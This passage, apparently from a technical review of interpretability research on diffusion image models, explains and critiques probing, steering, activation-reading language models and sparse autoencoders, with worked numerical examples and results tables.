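Steering random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the improvement. It also kept image quality slightly higher, so stronger steering in those layers might have reduced the difference. The last row uses the plain difference between the activations of the two runs, which had almost no effect even in the selected layers. Training the vectors therefore mattered more than the choice of layers.

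### Choices the prompt leaves open

Chen and colleagues located their layers with prompts that state the gender or race, but stereotypes appear when the prompt leaves these out. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied the choices the model makes in such cases. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* also uses prompts that leave attributes open, but it uses a language model to interpret the activations, a method that the next section covers.

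Zaleska and colleagues generated many images from prompts like "a photo of a person" and had a classifier label each one, for example as a man or a woman. They then trained a simple probe at every layer and denoising step to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes predicted the label clearly better after self-attention than after cross-attention, and best near the bottleneck.

The proposed explanation is that the text doesn't specify a gender for cross-attention to pass on, so the gender must come from the noise. One part of the noise may favour long hair and another lipstick, and self-attention combines these cues into one consistent person. This is plausible, but the probes alone can't confirm it. Self-attention combines information from the whole image, so gender might be easiest to read there even if another component determined it.

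The interventions give partial support. Steering adds the probe's direction to the activations, and fine-tuning retrains the chosen layers. The table shows how far the groups were from the target shares, with lower values being better:

| Intervention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
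| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

The advantage of self-attention over cross-attention depends on the kind of edit. Steering after self-attention corresponds to a gender split of about 56:44, compared with 76:24 after cross-attention and 90:10 without steering. With fine-tuning, however, cross-attention did better for age and race.

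Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model uses a different mechanism for choices the prompt leaves unstated than for those it states. Probes could tell the activations for "a photo of a person" from those for more specific prompts, with accuracies from 57% to 89%. But the prompts differ, so their activations would differ somewhat under any mechanism. Steering directions learned from prompts that state the gender balanced the images about as well as directions learned from neutral prompts (0.087 and 0.089). Directions learned from gendered prompts should not have worked this well if the two mechanisms were very different.

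In one experiment with SDXL, 100 images of "the USA president" were steered towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 layers succeeded in 91% of cases but did much more damage to the rest of the picture. For SANA, a diffusion transformer with 20 blocks, the evidence consists of example images, in which steering the six best layers changed the background less than steering all of them.

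### Patching and stitching with DreamReader

Most of these experiments needed their own code. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a single toolkit for disabling components, patching and steering, with the same settings and measures for each. The toolkit also supports edits to sparse features, which a later section describes.

In a small case study, Prakash and colleagues used stitching, which means training a small network to translate activations from one model into those of another. They translated from the bottleneck of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to that of the original. They took a steering direction from the fine-tuned model, as the difference between "a photo of a Black man" and "a photo of a man". In the original model, the translated direction changed a picture of a man to show a Black man. In a second example, a translated direction made a child look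 sad. The correspondence between the models' activations is unsurprising because they share most of their history, and two examples can't show how reliable the translation is.

In the second case study, Prakash and colleagues trained an edit in SDXL-Turbo that adds spectacles, separately for the shrinking layers, the bottleneck and the enlarging layers. For the lion Simba, the edit worked in the shrinking layers. For the pirate Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the enlarging layers, though there it also lowered the match with the prompt from 0.32 to 0.25. The best layers for the edit therefore depended on the character, much as the controlling layers in DeepFloyd depended on the artist.

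### Does a successful edit locate the cause?

Many of these papers use a method to pick out a location, show that an edit there changes the feature, and conclude that the model produces the feature there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Probes had picked out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple steering edit to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same edit to 16 random heads had little effect. This looks like strong evidence that the probes had found the right location.

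Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads now did about as well as the selected ones, and both worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. They also tested 24 single heads chosen at random, and five were as effective as the larger sets, although none of the five had stood out in the probes. The first comparison had favoured the selected heads because the probes and the simple edit relied on the same activations.

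An earlier study of language models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that causal tracing results were unrelated to where edits to stored facts succeed.

Image models may behave differently, and none of the studies above includes the full Wang and Veitch test on one. But the results for Stable Diffusion 3 suggest the same conclusion, since trained vectors worked fairly well in random layers and untrained ones failed in the selected layers. An edit can succeed because later layers respond to a strong enough signal from almost anywhere. Such an edit shows that the location gives control over the feature, which is useful for an engineer who wants to fix the blue cube. Explaining why the cube came out blue requires further evidence, such as a test that disables the component in the original run and a comparison with equally well-trained edits elsewhere.

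Deleting the part of a network that seems to hold a concept does not always remove the concept. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reported finding individual neurons responsible for reproducing memorized training images, and proposed deleting these neurons to stop the copying. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that such deletions did not remove the images from the model, at least not without harming its general quality. Different text embeddings could trigger the same image through different activations, and different deletion methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same image.

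## Reading the network's activations with probes and language models

Interventions such as causal tracing show how the image changes when an activation changes, but not what information the activation holds. To find out, researchers train a second model to predict something about the image from the activations. This model can range from a weighted sum to a language model with eight billion parameters. A larger model can answer more questions, but it is harder to tell whether its answers come from the activations or from the second model itself.

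### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training sets the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ but leaves the denoising network unchanged. Suppose a probe for "the cube is red" has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0.5. For the activation (0.8, 0.6), the sum is 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. For (−0.5, 0.9), the sum is −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20.

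Researchers keep the probe simple so that it cannot do much computing itself. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the left object is the cube and −1 if it is the sphere, and another is 1 if the left object is red and −1 if it is blue. The cube is red exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers, cannot get all four combinations right, but a small neural network could by learning to multiply them. So if a linear probe predicts the cube's colour well on new images, the denoising network has probably already combined the colour with the object.

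### Depth and the salient object

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used linear probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained only on two-dimensional images and their captions, represents the depth of a scene. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and used two other networks to label them. TRACER outlined the salient object (the one that stands out most from its background), and MiDaS estimated the relative depth at every pixel. They then removed offensive or damaged images, flat ones such as comic art, and those in which TRACER found no object, which left 246 images for training and 371 for testing.

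They trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. The probe for the salient object is

$$\hat d = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Interp}(W h)\big)$$

Here $h$ contains one vector for each position in the layer's grid. The same matrix $W$ turns each vector into a score for "object" and a score for "background". $\mathrm{Interp}$ enlarges the grid to 512 by 512 pixels. The depth probe produces one number per position and has no softmax.

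Chen and colleagues compare the predicted outlines with TRACER's using the Dice coefficient, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Two outlines that cover 100 and 80 points and share 72 have a Dice coefficient of 144/180, or 0.8. For depth, they report the root mean squared error. The scores below for the denoising network are averages over the layers in its enlarging half, while those for random weights are the best from any layer.

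| Activations | Object, step 5 (Dice) | Object, step 15 (Dice) | Depth, step 5 (error) | Depth, step 15 (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The last row is a control that uses an untrained network. With up to 1,280 numbers per position, a probe may find accidental patterns, but it would find them in an untrained network too. The large gap between the trained and untrained networks indicates that the information comes from training.

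The probes were nearly as accurate at step 5 as at the end. In one example, the probe outlined the salient object at step 2, when TRACER could not find it in the decoded picture. In another, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS did so only at step 11. These comparisons exaggerate the probe's advantage. Chen and colleagues decoded the latent image with its remaining noise, although the provisional clean image would have shown more, and neither TRACER nor MiDaS was built for noisy pictures.

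### Does the network use what a probe finds?

Later layers may ignore information that a probe can read. For instance, FLUX.1 can often do without the relations between words in the text embedding. Spingarn and colleagues could show this only by removing those relations.

A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest. For instance, distant objects are often blurred, so a probe for depth might detect blur instead.

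Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether they could move an object by changing what the probe reads. They shifted the outline of the salient object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline $d'$. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \frac{\partial L\big(p(h), d'\big)}{\partial h}$$

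where $L$ measures the mismatch between the probe's prediction and the shifted outline, and $\eta$ (eta) is the size of the adjustment. They changed self-attention layers in the enlarging half of the U-Net during the first five steps, and kept the prompt and the seed the same.

With five shifts for each test image, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new image was 0.69. For the original images it was 0.46, well above zero because the shifted outlines still overlapped the old ones. For depth, the researchers changed all the self-attention layers in the first three steps, and the median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original images.

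This is good evidence that the network uses the information. Chen and colleagues compared the results only with unchanged images, not with random changes of the same size, but a random change is unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. Changes made late in the run could not move the object effectively.

In a few other examples, the researchers added a second object to the depth map and gradually increased its distance. The object appeared in the image and receded, sometimes becoming blurred. In one case it also became smaller, but the researchers had drawn it smaller in the depth map, so this does not show that the model applies perspective by itself.

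### Semantic directions at the bottleneck

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) searched for a change $\Delta h$ to the U-Net's bottleneck activations that has a desired effect on the image, such as making a face smile, rather than starting by reading the activations. Each of their models denoises pixels, takes no prompt, and has learned one type of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches.

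CLIP guides the search. The difference between its vectors for "smiling face" and "face" gives a text direction $\Delta T$, and the difference between its vectors for the edited and the original image gives an image direction $\Delta I$. Training reduces the mismatch between the two:

$$L_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I \rVert\, \lVert \Delta T \rVert}$$

If $\Delta T$ is (1, 0) and $\Delta I$ is (3, 4), the fraction is 3/5 and the loss is 0.4. A second term keeps the edited image close to the original. In most experiments, a small network produces $\Delta h$ from the bottleneck activations and the step number. Training it took about 20 minutes on three graphics processors.

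To apply the change, Kwon and colleagues modify a deterministic scheduler called DDIM. Each DDIM step combines the provisional clean image $P_t$ with a term $D_t$ that puts some of the predicted noise back. They use the edited noise prediction only in $P_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

If the edit affected both the clean-image term and the noise term, its effects would almost cancel. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.50 and $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.52, and the edit raises the predicted noise at one pixel by 1. The clean-image term falls by 0.72 and the noise term rises by 0.69, so the pixel changes by only −0.03. If the noise term keeps the original prediction, the pixel changes by −0.72. The method applies the edit only in the early part of the run. It leaves the rest unchanged, except for adding some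 random noise near the end to improve quality.

The modified scheduler turned out to be unnecessary. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that making the change larger produces very similar edits and saves a second pass through the U-Net at each step. The paper also finds directions without labels or CLIP, by calculating which small changes at the bottleneck would most alter the noise prediction for a given image.

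Several properties make the bottleneck convenient for editing. A change that made one face smile also worked on other faces, whereas a change to the noise prediction distorted them. Scaling the change adjusted the smile smoothly, and reversing it had the opposite effect, even though it had not been trained to do so. Several changes could also be added together. In a study, 80 people compared these edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model. They preferred the bottleneck edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces and 63% for unfamiliar changes, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar character.

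A bottleneck direction therefore gives good control, but it is weaker evidence of how the network normally draws a smile. The search accepts any change that CLIP recognises as smiling, and does not compare activations for smiling and non-smiling faces.

Later work has used the bottleneck in latent diffusion models as well. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to transfer artistic styles. The paper reports that the bottleneck activations for different artists form separate clusters at every noise level it examined, though these clusters are only a visible pattern.

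### Detecting and correcting missing objects

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no bottleneck, but their text tokens collect information from the image as it forms. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an object's token shows that the object is missing from the image.

They generated images with FLUX.1 Dev from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", and kept the cases in which two vision models agreed on whether an object was present. For each kind of object, they used equal numbers of present and absent cases, so that a probe could not succeed by learning which objects often go missing. The final set had 822 examples, 168 of them for testing. They trained a linear probe on the object's key vector in each of the network's 1,368 attention heads. Image tokens match their queries against these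 keys to collect information from the text.

Probes in the early layers were close to chance, probably because the text tokens had not yet received enough information from the image. In the middle layers, the best head reached 91.0%, and 300 heads exceeded 80%. The signal was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the best 100 heads exceeded 77%. All these results are for T5's tokens, because CLIP's contained little of the information.

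The probes mostly describe the current state of the image. At the start of a run, they predict "absent" even for objects that will appear later, and the prediction changes as the object becomes visible in the provisional clean image. Whether an object was visible in that image agreed with the finished picture in 40.9% of cases early in the run and 96.5% in the middle. If the probes still predict "absent" in the middle of the run, the object will therefore probably be missing from the finished picture.

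To correct omissions, Baek and colleagues calculate the average difference between the keys of absent and present objects, and move the keys towards "absent":

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{absent}] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{present}], \qquad k \leftarrow k + \alpha\, s\, \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

The number $s$ is the standard deviation of the examples along this direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $s = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 5$, the strength chosen for FLUX.1, the key moves by 1.5. The method makes this change in the 300 heads with the most accurate probes, during the first 15 of 30 steps. It changes the tokens of all the requested objects from the start, without waiting for a probe to detect an omission.

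The table shows how often FLUX.1 Dev drew the requested objects correctly, in per cent:

| Change to the keys | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 objects | 6 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 63 | 44 | 29 | 18 |
| Towards "absent", best 300 heads | 92 | 71 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Towards "present", best 300 heads | 72 | 40 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Random direction, best 300 heads | 84 | 65 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
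| Towards "absent", 300 random heads | 82 | 67 | 55 | 31 | 17 |
| Towards "absent", all heads | 90 | 74 | 50 | 33 | 32 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the correction raised accuracy from 82% to 89% for two objects and from 24% to 35% for six.

The opposite effects of the two directions show that the signal affects the network's output. But a random direction produced about half the improvement for four and six objects, so part of the benefit seems to come from disturbing the keys in almost any way. In a more specific test, the researchers took 100 images with missing objects and changed the token of one missing object, which then appeared in 70% of cases. When they instead changed the tokens of objects already present, the missing object appeared in 14%.

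Baek and colleagues attribute the result to the model becoming more aware of the omission. A simpler explanation that also fits is that keeping the keys in the "absent" state may prolong the word's influence, since in an ordinary run they are in that state while the image tokens still need information to draw the object.

The method would probably do little to help the model match colours to objects in a prompt with a red cube and a blue sphere. In FLUX.1, the score for this kind of matching rose only from 0.792 to 0.801, although the score for shapes rose from 0.500 to 0.582. The correction also sometimes produces extra copies of an object.

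### A language model that reads activations

A linear probe can predict only the property it was trained to predict. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), to answer open-ended questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DAO extends LatentQA, a method for asking questions about the activations of language models.

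DAO produces an answer in three stages:

1. It takes the image tokens from one of three blocks of the denoising network (block 8, 14 or 20 of 24). For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, these are 1,024 vectors of 1,536 numbers each.
2. A small convolutional network condenses them into 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length that the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses.
3. The 64 vectors replace the embeddings of 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question, and Llama writes an answer.

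Each condensed vector $g_i$ is first rescaled to the length of the placeholder embedding $v_i$ that it replaces:

$$\tilde v_i = \lVert v_i \rVert\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}$$

Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate versions for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run. Training adjusted the convolutional network and small matrices added to Llama. Each version took about nine days to train on one graphics processor.

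The training data came from 500,000 prompts, with one image and one activation sample for each. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about five question-answer pairs per image, 2,499,010 in all. Two of the five are about what the prompt says, and three are about visible details that the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one such detail is the letter's colour, which is dark green. To remove questions with obvious answers, the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna try to answer the questions about visible details without the prompt or the image. They replaced any pair whose answer it guessed correctly with enough confidence.

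### How much of an answer is a guess?

A language model can write a plausible answer even if the activations don't contain one. It may guess from the question alone, for example by naming a common colour when asked about a person's helmet. After training on 500,000 images, it may also have learned what Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually generates.

Yamamoto and colleagues measured this on 1,000 new prompts with 6,000 questions. As controls, they gave DAO no activations, or activations shuffled among the questions so that they usually belonged to a different image. They also had a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters answer from the provisional clean image at the same step. The table shows the share of correct answers at step 6:

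| Input besides the question | Content of the prompt | Details the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DAO, no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO, shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model, provisional image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO, correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash judged these answers. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the main evaluation, but it had also written the training answers and might have favoured wording similar to its own. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of DAO's answers.

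The correct activations clearly help, but more than a third of the answers about open details were right without any activations. Readers can't tell from the wording of a single answer whether it comes from the activations or from a guess. The shuffled activations are the stricter control, because DAO still receives the kind of input it was trained on, but from the wrong image.

DAO might also answer by recovering the prompt from the activations and guessing the remaining details from it. For the prompt "a firefighter", it might say the person wears a helmet even if the activations contain no information about one. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model the prompt, and gave the vision-language model both the prompt and the provisional image. Both models answered 80% to 90% of the questions about the prompt correctly, but DAO did better at every step on details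 the prompt left unspecified.

This control is incomplete, because DAO had trained on about 1.5 million answers about open details in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, and the other models had not. A fairer comparison would train Llama on the same questions with the prompt in place of the activations. Another test would compare the answers for two images made from the same prompt with different seeds. Guesses from the prompt would be the same for both, while answers based on the activations should match each image.

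The comparison with the decoded provisional image has a similar weakness. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the activations contain details that the vision-language model cannot readily recover from that image. This is true of the model they used, but a model trained on blurred provisional images might recover more.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, since the information may be missing or DAO may have failed to extract it. For example, DAO's accuracy on colours improved considerably between steps 6 and 21, which could mean that the network determines colours late or that they are harder to extract early on. Each version of DAO also became less accurate at steps far from the one it was trained on.

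DAO receives only image tokens, and the information may also be in text-side tokens. Li and colleagues showed that in Qwen-Image, the identity of an apple can move into formatting tokens on the text side. In an October 2026 study that Yamamoto and colleagues discuss, Dahary and colleagues trained a language model to read the text-side tokens of diffusion transformers. They found that these tokens contain substantial information about the final image even at early steps, although their questions covered only images of a single person.

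### Using the reader to steer the image

If DAO's answers reflect the content of the image, changing the image model until the answers change should also change the picture. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training small additions to the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5. For a pencil sketch, the training made DAO prefer the answer "Pencil" to "Photography" when asked about the medium:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln\!\Big(1 + e^{-(\ell_n^{+} - \ell_n^{-})}\Big)$$

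Here $\ell_n^{+}$ and $\ell_n^{-}$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the desired and undesired answers to question $n$. The loss is 0.13 if $\ell_n^{+}$ is 2 higher than $\ell_n^{-}$, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Another term keeps DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original answers.

They compared this with the same training through the vision-language model, and with Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns a change from pairs of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The test covered eight attributes, including artistic styles, rain and golden-hour light. Since a strong edit can succeed by replacing the whole picture, they set limits on how much the images could change on average according to DreamSim, a measure of visual difference. The table shows the success rates:

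| Method | DreamSim limit 0.3 | DreamSim limit 0.4 | DreamSim limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| DAO | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

DAO's large advantage at the strictest limit may depend partly on which strengths the researchers tested. They tested six strengths for DAO, starting at half the training strength, but only four for Concept Sliders, starting at the full training strength. Concept Sliders had no successes within the limit for three of the eight attributes, and weaker settings might have produced some. The researchers also chose the best strengths using the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used to report the results.

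Successful steering makes it unlikely that DAO's answers come from accidental patterns unrelated to the image. But the training changes the network's weights, so the steering result does not show that the original network uses the information DAO reads.

### Tracing an answer back to components

Yamamoto and colleagues also used DAO to look for the components behind an attribute. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. Replacing each component in turn would have required a separate test for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

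$$\text{score}(c) = \big(w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}}\big) \cdot \bar g_c$$

In this formula, $w_c$ is the output of component $c$ in each run, and $\bar g_c$ is the sensitivity of DAO's preference for "red" over "blue" to that output, averaged over 32 points between the two runs. The sensitivity is averaged because its value at a single point can be misleading. If the outputs differ by (0.2, −0.1) and the average sensitivity is (3, 1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

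The researchers scored 1,375 components, mostly attention heads, and tested the scores by replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other run at every denoising step. Replacing four components switched the attribute in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 did so in 86%. The figures were 33% and 60% for components found through the vision-language model, and 8% and 13% for random ones. The advantage over the vision-language model depended on the attribute. For the colour of a door, both methods did equally well with 16 or more components.

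Some components scored among the highest for every attribute, especially one in the network's first block, which processes the incoming latent image. Replacing its output may bring in much of the other image, so a successful replacement does not show that this component is responsible for door colour in particular.

To address this problem, the researchers also trained edits that could change only eight components. On average, the edits succeeded in 34% of images when they used the components found for the target attribute, 17% with those found for another attribute, and 8% with random ones. Edits trained on random components mostly failed, unlike in the language model that Wang and Veitch studied, although stronger edits might have worked better. When the edit was meant to turn red doors blue, the success rates were 33%, 25% and 10%, so components found for a different attribute worked almost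 as well as those found for door colour.

All of these results come from one image model, with one training run for each version of DAO. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute this to the cost of training. They also note that they have not checked the language models' judgements against people's.

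## Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features from activations, without labels or questions from researchers, and describes each activation as a mixture of a few of these features. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. With a probe or a language model, they can only get answers to the questions they ask about an activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on language models, treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels.

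### Why one neuron responds to several things

A single neuron (one of the numbers in a layer's activations) often responds to several unrelated things. This makes it unreliable to list what a layer represents by the simplest method, which is to check which images raise each neuron. The usual explanation is superposition. *One-step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) starts from this explanation in its work on image models.

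A layer that gives each feature its own neuron can represent only as many features as it has neurons. A layer can represent many more if each feature is a direction across all the neurons and the directions overlap little. In a layer of $d$ neurons, there are at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are at most $\varepsilon$. For $d = 1{,}280$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this is $e^{14.4}$, or about 1.8 million directions.

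Each neuron then responds to many features. When many features are active at once, their overlaps add up and they interfere with each other. The arrangement works if only a few are active for any one input, which is plausible for images, since a picture of a red cube involves very few of the things a model can draw.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $s$, one per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

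$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training sets the matrices and the constants $b$ and $b_{\text{act}}$.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and the autoencoder has learned four features and may use two at a time. The constants are zero, and the encoder scores a feature by its dot product with the activation. For the activation (1.66, 1.12, 0.9), the result is:

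| Feature | Direction | Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| cube | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| fur | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| shadow | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.79 | 0 |

The rebuilt activation is 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2, 0.9), and the squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. The first neuron is high for both red and fur, so it would be hard to interpret on its own, but the features separate red from fur.

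Surkov and colleagues train with the loss

$$L = \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h - h'_{\text{aux}} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 1/32$, concerns dead features, which have stayed at zero for the last 10 million training examples. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activation from the 256 dead features with the highest scores ($h'_{\text{aux}}$), so that training can make them active again. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

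Nothing in this loss rewards features that make sense to people, so researchers have to check that separately.

### Features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. They switched off each block in turn and chose the four with the largest effect on the image. For each one, they trained an autoencoder on what the block adds to its input, using 384 million vectors from 1.5 million prompts. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features, four times the number of neurons. The early versions allowed 10 active features per position, and the best later versions allowed 160.

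The language model GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions for one block in the shrinking half of the network. The researchers gave it images in which a feature was inactive, weakly active or strongly active, along with copies in which the inactive regions were masked. Its descriptions include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". GPT-4o's captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, so the researchers interpreted those features themselves.

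They tested the features of the first block in three ways:

- **Do the images for a feature have something in common?** The average CLIP similarity between images that strongly activated the same feature was 0.76. It was 0.65 for the block's neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt.
- **Is the feature active when it should be?** The researchers generated images from the 100 prompts closest to each description. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of them, compared with 6% for random prompts.
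- **Does the feature produce what its description says?** They switched on one feature, turned off all the others in the block, and generated an image from an empty prompt. These images had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the description. Images that strongly activated the feature scored 0.21, and random images 0.12.

The last test is the most convincing, because GPT-4o had not seen the images made from the empty prompt.

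### What the four blocks do

To edit an image, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's direction $f$ to the block's output at chosen positions:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

$\Delta D_{ij}$ is what the block adds at position $(i,j)$, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edit there. These edits suggested that the block in the shrinking half sets the composition. In the enlarging half, one block adds local details and the next adds colour, texture and style. The bottleneck block's role remained unclear because edits there had only subtle effects.

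Measurements partly support these roles. When the researchers changed a feature's strength in the style block, the pixels where it was active changed by 125 on average and the rest by 27, on a scale up to 765. In the composition block the figures were 148 and 116, so its features affected the whole picture. (The paper's table labels the two regions the other way round, but its text makes the order clear.)

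A larger test used 296 pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". The researchers generated both images from the same noise, found the features that differed most between the two animals, and moved them from one run to the other. They kept only pairs in which both images matched their prompts and the software outlined the right regions. For the same amount of overall change, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere.

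Copying the whole activation within the outline was also very effective, and edits that transferred more features came closer to the same result. The main advantage of sparse features is therefore that they allow smaller, more selective edits.

For edits to colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from the style block. For the other edits, most came from the detail block. Very few came from the composition block, although it had a large effect when the researchers edited images by hand. This may be because the two images in a test pair often have nearly the same composition, so composition features would not stand out.

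### Do the features work over more steps?

The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but they explained the activations well throughout SDXL Turbo's four-step process and the 20 or more steps of ordinary SDXL. The set of active features changed little after the early steps. Edits worked in SDXL without retraining, and starting them later preserved more of the original image.

Guidance complicates these edits, because a feature added to the predictions both with and without the prompt largely cancels out. In one example, a tiger texture did not appear when Surkov and colleagues added it to both predictions. It appeared when they added it only to the prediction with the prompt, and most clearly when they also subtracted it from the prediction without the prompt.

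They also trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, and used its features in FLUX.1 Dev too. The evidence consists of example images. To get good results, they added a feature after every layer from 18 onwards, a much broader intervention than changing layer 18 alone.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a sparse autoencoder trained on whole runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that one feature covers all the steps. This method shows more clearly when a feature acts, but it explains 47% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same runs.

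### Coarse and fine information

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, used sparse autoencoders to compare layers and noise levels. They added noise to real photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and averaged each layer's activations over all positions. They then looked at the ten photographs that most activated each feature and measured how much their class labels varied. The table shows the average standard deviation of the labels for the 1,000 most active features, where a low value means that a feature is specific to a class:

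| Layer | Cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | Varied objects (Caltech-101) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First enlarging stage | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second enlarging stage | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third enlarging stage | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck holds coarse information, such as an object's overall shape, which is enough to tell a ship from an elephant. The second enlarging stage holds the finer details that distinguish breeds, and the third holds textures such as grass.

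The measure is crude because it treats labels as quantities. A mix of breeds 1 and 2 gets a much purer score than a mix of breeds 1 and 37, whatever the animals look like. If the 37 breeds have consecutive numbers, ten random photographs would give a value of about 10, so even the best result for breeds is not far from chance.

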